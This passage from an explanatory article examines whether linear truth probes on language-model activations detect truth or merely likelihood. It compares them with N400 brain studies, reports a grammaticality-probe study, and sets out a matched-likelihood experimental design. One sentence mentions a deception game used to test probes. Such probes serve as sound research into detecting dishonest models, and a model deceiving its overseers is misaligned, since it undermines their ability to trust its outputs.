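Slocum and colleagues also examined what one of their probes had learned by comparing its direction with the features found by a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally responds to one kind of content. Some of the 20 most closely aligned features responded to false claims, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to words that mark something as normal rather than surprising. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise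 than ordinary web text does, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference. "Normal" is close in meaning to "expected", so the probe may have tracked something related to predictability despite the control for generated text.

### Where the comparison with brain studies breaks down

Researchers define the N400 by its timing, polarity and position on the scalp. They don't need to know which sentences are true to measure it, and they can't adjust it to separate true sentences from false ones. A truth probe is the product of exactly such an adjustment. The closer counterparts are these:

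| | Brains | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Signal defined without truth labels | N400 | surprisal |
| Classifier fitted to truth labels | decoder trained on brain recordings | truth probe |

The N400 doesn't track truth in "A robin is not a bird", but this doesn't imply that truth probes will fail. The result is more like BERT's prediction of "bird" after "A robin is not a" than like a failed probe. Information about truth could exist elsewhere in both systems, and Fischler's participants did judge the sentences correctly.

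A probe's success is also less surprising than a difference in a fixed signal would be. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations at each layer and word position. With that many inputs, a linear classifier can fit almost any labeling of a few hundred statements, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training statements is close to meaningless. Testing on new statements rules out memorisation, but a confound shared by both sets will still help the probe.

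A decoder trained to recognise truth in brain recordings would need the same controls. If it were trained on EEG from Fischler's affirmative sentences, it could learn that a small N400 means "true" and would then classify the negated sentences backwards, as many early truth probes did. If participants pressed one button for "true" and another for "false", the decoder could instead detect which finger they were preparing to move. Switching which button meant "true" from trial to trial would prevent this, much as Jayabahu changed the meanings of the answer letters in his deception game.

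Other differences make the problem easier in models. Cloze probability comes from a separate group of people and is imprecise for rare words, whereas a model's log probabilities come from the same system as its activations and have no sampling error. A model also normally produces nearly the same activations each time it processes a sentence, so researchers don't have to average over trials. Repeating a sentence therefore adds no evidence, and a general conclusion requires many different sentences and several models.

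### How researchers separated grammar from likelihood

Grammaticality, like truth, can be confused with likelihood. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, so the sentence may be more likely than a long, unusual one that is grammatical. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether linear probes can detect grammaticality separately from likelihood. They made corrupted copies of 50,000 sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained probes to distinguish the copies from the originals.

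On existing grammar tests, the probes generally ranked sentences better than average log probability per token did. When both sentences were grammatical and only one was plausible, log probability ranked them better. A probe that merely measured likelihood better should have done better on both comparisons, so the two results together are more informative than the success on grammar alone. A similar test for truth probes would include pairs of true statements that differ in likelihood, which a good probe should score about equally.

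Wang and colleagues also correlated probe scores with log probabilities. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.47 across six models and three datasets, so the probes were not just measuring likelihood. Adding log probability as an input to the probes did not consistently improve accuracy. This does not rule out a role for likelihood, because the activations already contained much of the same information. Another linear model, using the last token's activations, explained 51% to 68% of the variance in log probability.

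Their results on Dutch depended on how they compared the probe with log probability. In closely matched pairs, Gemma-2-9B gave the grammatical sentence the higher log probability 86% of the time, and the probe scored it higher 84% of the time. When they pooled all the sentences, log probability had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.73 for the probe. Pooled sentences differ in length, topic and word rarity, all of which affect log probability. Some of a truth probe's advantage over likelihood on pooled statements may therefore come from the pooling.

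### A design with matched likelihoods

None of these checks holds likelihood constant while truth varies. Doing so requires false endings that are as likely as true ones, which are easier to find when a sentence has many correct endings than when it has only one. Germany has nine neighbours, so after "Germany borders" a model must divide its probability among several correct countries. A small neighbour may then be no more likely than a large country that is not a neighbour. With roughly 190 countries, there are more than 1,600 candidate pairs of one true and one false ending.

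For each pair, researchers would compute the log probability of both countries after "Germany borders" and after "Germany does not border". They would keep only pairs in which the two countries have matching log probabilities in each context. The log probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Sentence | Truth | Log probability of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Germany borders Luxembourg. | true | −5.1 |
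| Germany borders Italy. | false | −5.0 |
| Germany does not border Luxembourg. | false | −4.6 |
| Germany does not border Italy. | true | −4.7 |

The logarithms are natural, so a difference of 0.1 means one country is about 10% more probable than the other. The same design works with quantifiers, by replacing "does not" with a contrast between "most" and "few". Negation is simpler, though, because people can disagree about how many counts as "few".

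Matching sentences for likelihood creates a new imbalance in word frequency, since "Italy" is a more common word than "Luxembourg". The four sentences remove this imbalance because each country appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one. They also separate truth from whether the two countries match, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's truth without changing the match.

Researchers would train the probe on other material, record its score *s* for each sentence, and fit the regression

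s = β₀ + β_t·t + β_m·m + β_p·p + β_l·l + u + error

Here *t* is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, *m* is +1 if the countries share a border and −1 if they don't, and *p* is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The log probability is *l*, and *u* allows each set of four sentences to have its own average score. Because *t* = *m*·*p*, the effect of truth is the interaction between *m* and *p*. Across the four sentences, *t*, *m* and *p* are uncorrelated, so the regression can estimate their effects separately. Including *l* corrects for small differences in log probability that remain after matching.

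Matched sentences alone say little about how strongly likelihood affects the score. Researchers could add "France", a likelier true ending than "Luxembourg", and "Peru", a less likely false ending than "Italy". The difference between France and Luxembourg then shows the effect of likelihood with truth held constant. The hypotheses predict the following differences in the probe's score:

| What the probe tracks | True minus false, affirmative | True minus false, negated | France minus Luxembourg, affirmative |
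|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | positive | positive | zero |
| Likelihood | zero | zero | positive |
| Whether the countries share a border | positive | negative | zero |
| The word "not" | zero | zero | zero |

Real probes will probably show a mixture of these effects. Suppose the true sentence scores 6 points higher than the false one in the affirmative pair and 2 points higher in the negated pair. The average, 4, is due to truth, so β_t is 2. Half the difference, 2, is due to the match, so β_m is 1. If France also scores 3 points higher than Luxembourg and its log probability is 3 units higher, β_l is about 1. This probe would track truth, but a sufficiently likely false statement could still score higher than a true one.

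Likelihood is predicted to make no difference within matched pairs, so the experiment needs enough items for a null result to be informative. If the effect of truth varied between sets with a standard deviation of 3 points, 200 sets would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4 points, which is narrow enough to distinguish the 4-point effect in the example from zero.

The same sentences could also serve as training data. Within each polarity, truth would be uncorrelated with likelihood, so the likelihood term in the earlier formula for the difference of means would vanish even if affirmative and negated statements did not cancel each other out. Likelihood should still vary between sets so that logistic regression can learn to ignore it. Adding nonsensical endings, such as "Germany borders Wednesday", would allow a comparison with false endings of the same likelihood. None of the studies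 in the table makes this comparison.

### Practical limits

Matching might select facts that the model hasn't learned. A model may give Italy and Luxembourg the same probability because the prompt has many correct answers, or because it hasn't reliably learned Germany's borders. Researchers would have to test this separately, for example by asking "Does Germany border Italy?" in several ways. Even then, the design can't distinguish truth from common belief.

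Models also divide words into tokens. Suppose a model splits "Luxembourg" into two tokens with log probabilities of −5.0 and −0.1, while "Italy" is a single token with −5.0. The sums, −5.1 and −5.0, are nearly equal. But the average per token is −2.55 for "Luxembourg", which makes it look far more likely than "Italy". Researchers should match the sums and, where possible, use words with the same number of tokens. They also need to select sentences separately for each model, because models split words differently and assign them different probabilities.

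Researchers also choose whether to match the probability of the last word or of the whole sentence. Within the affirmative pair, and within the negated pair, all the words before the country are identical, so both methods give the same difference. The methods can give different results between the two pairs, because "does not" changes the probability of the sentence before the country appears. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing true and false sentences within each polarity. They should also include the full stop, since it may be more probable after one country than after another.

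Results can also depend on which token the probe takes its activations from. When Marks and Tegmark used the country's name, the main differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" formed a group whether or not they were true. They used the full stop instead, but in LLaMA-2-70B it carried information about the whole statement for cities and not for Spanish translations. Ying and colleagues tested their probes on activations averaged over all the tokens of a reply, which dilutes any signal that appears only at the end. The balance between truth and likelihood may differ between the last word and the full stop, so a matched experiment should report results for each separately, at every layer.
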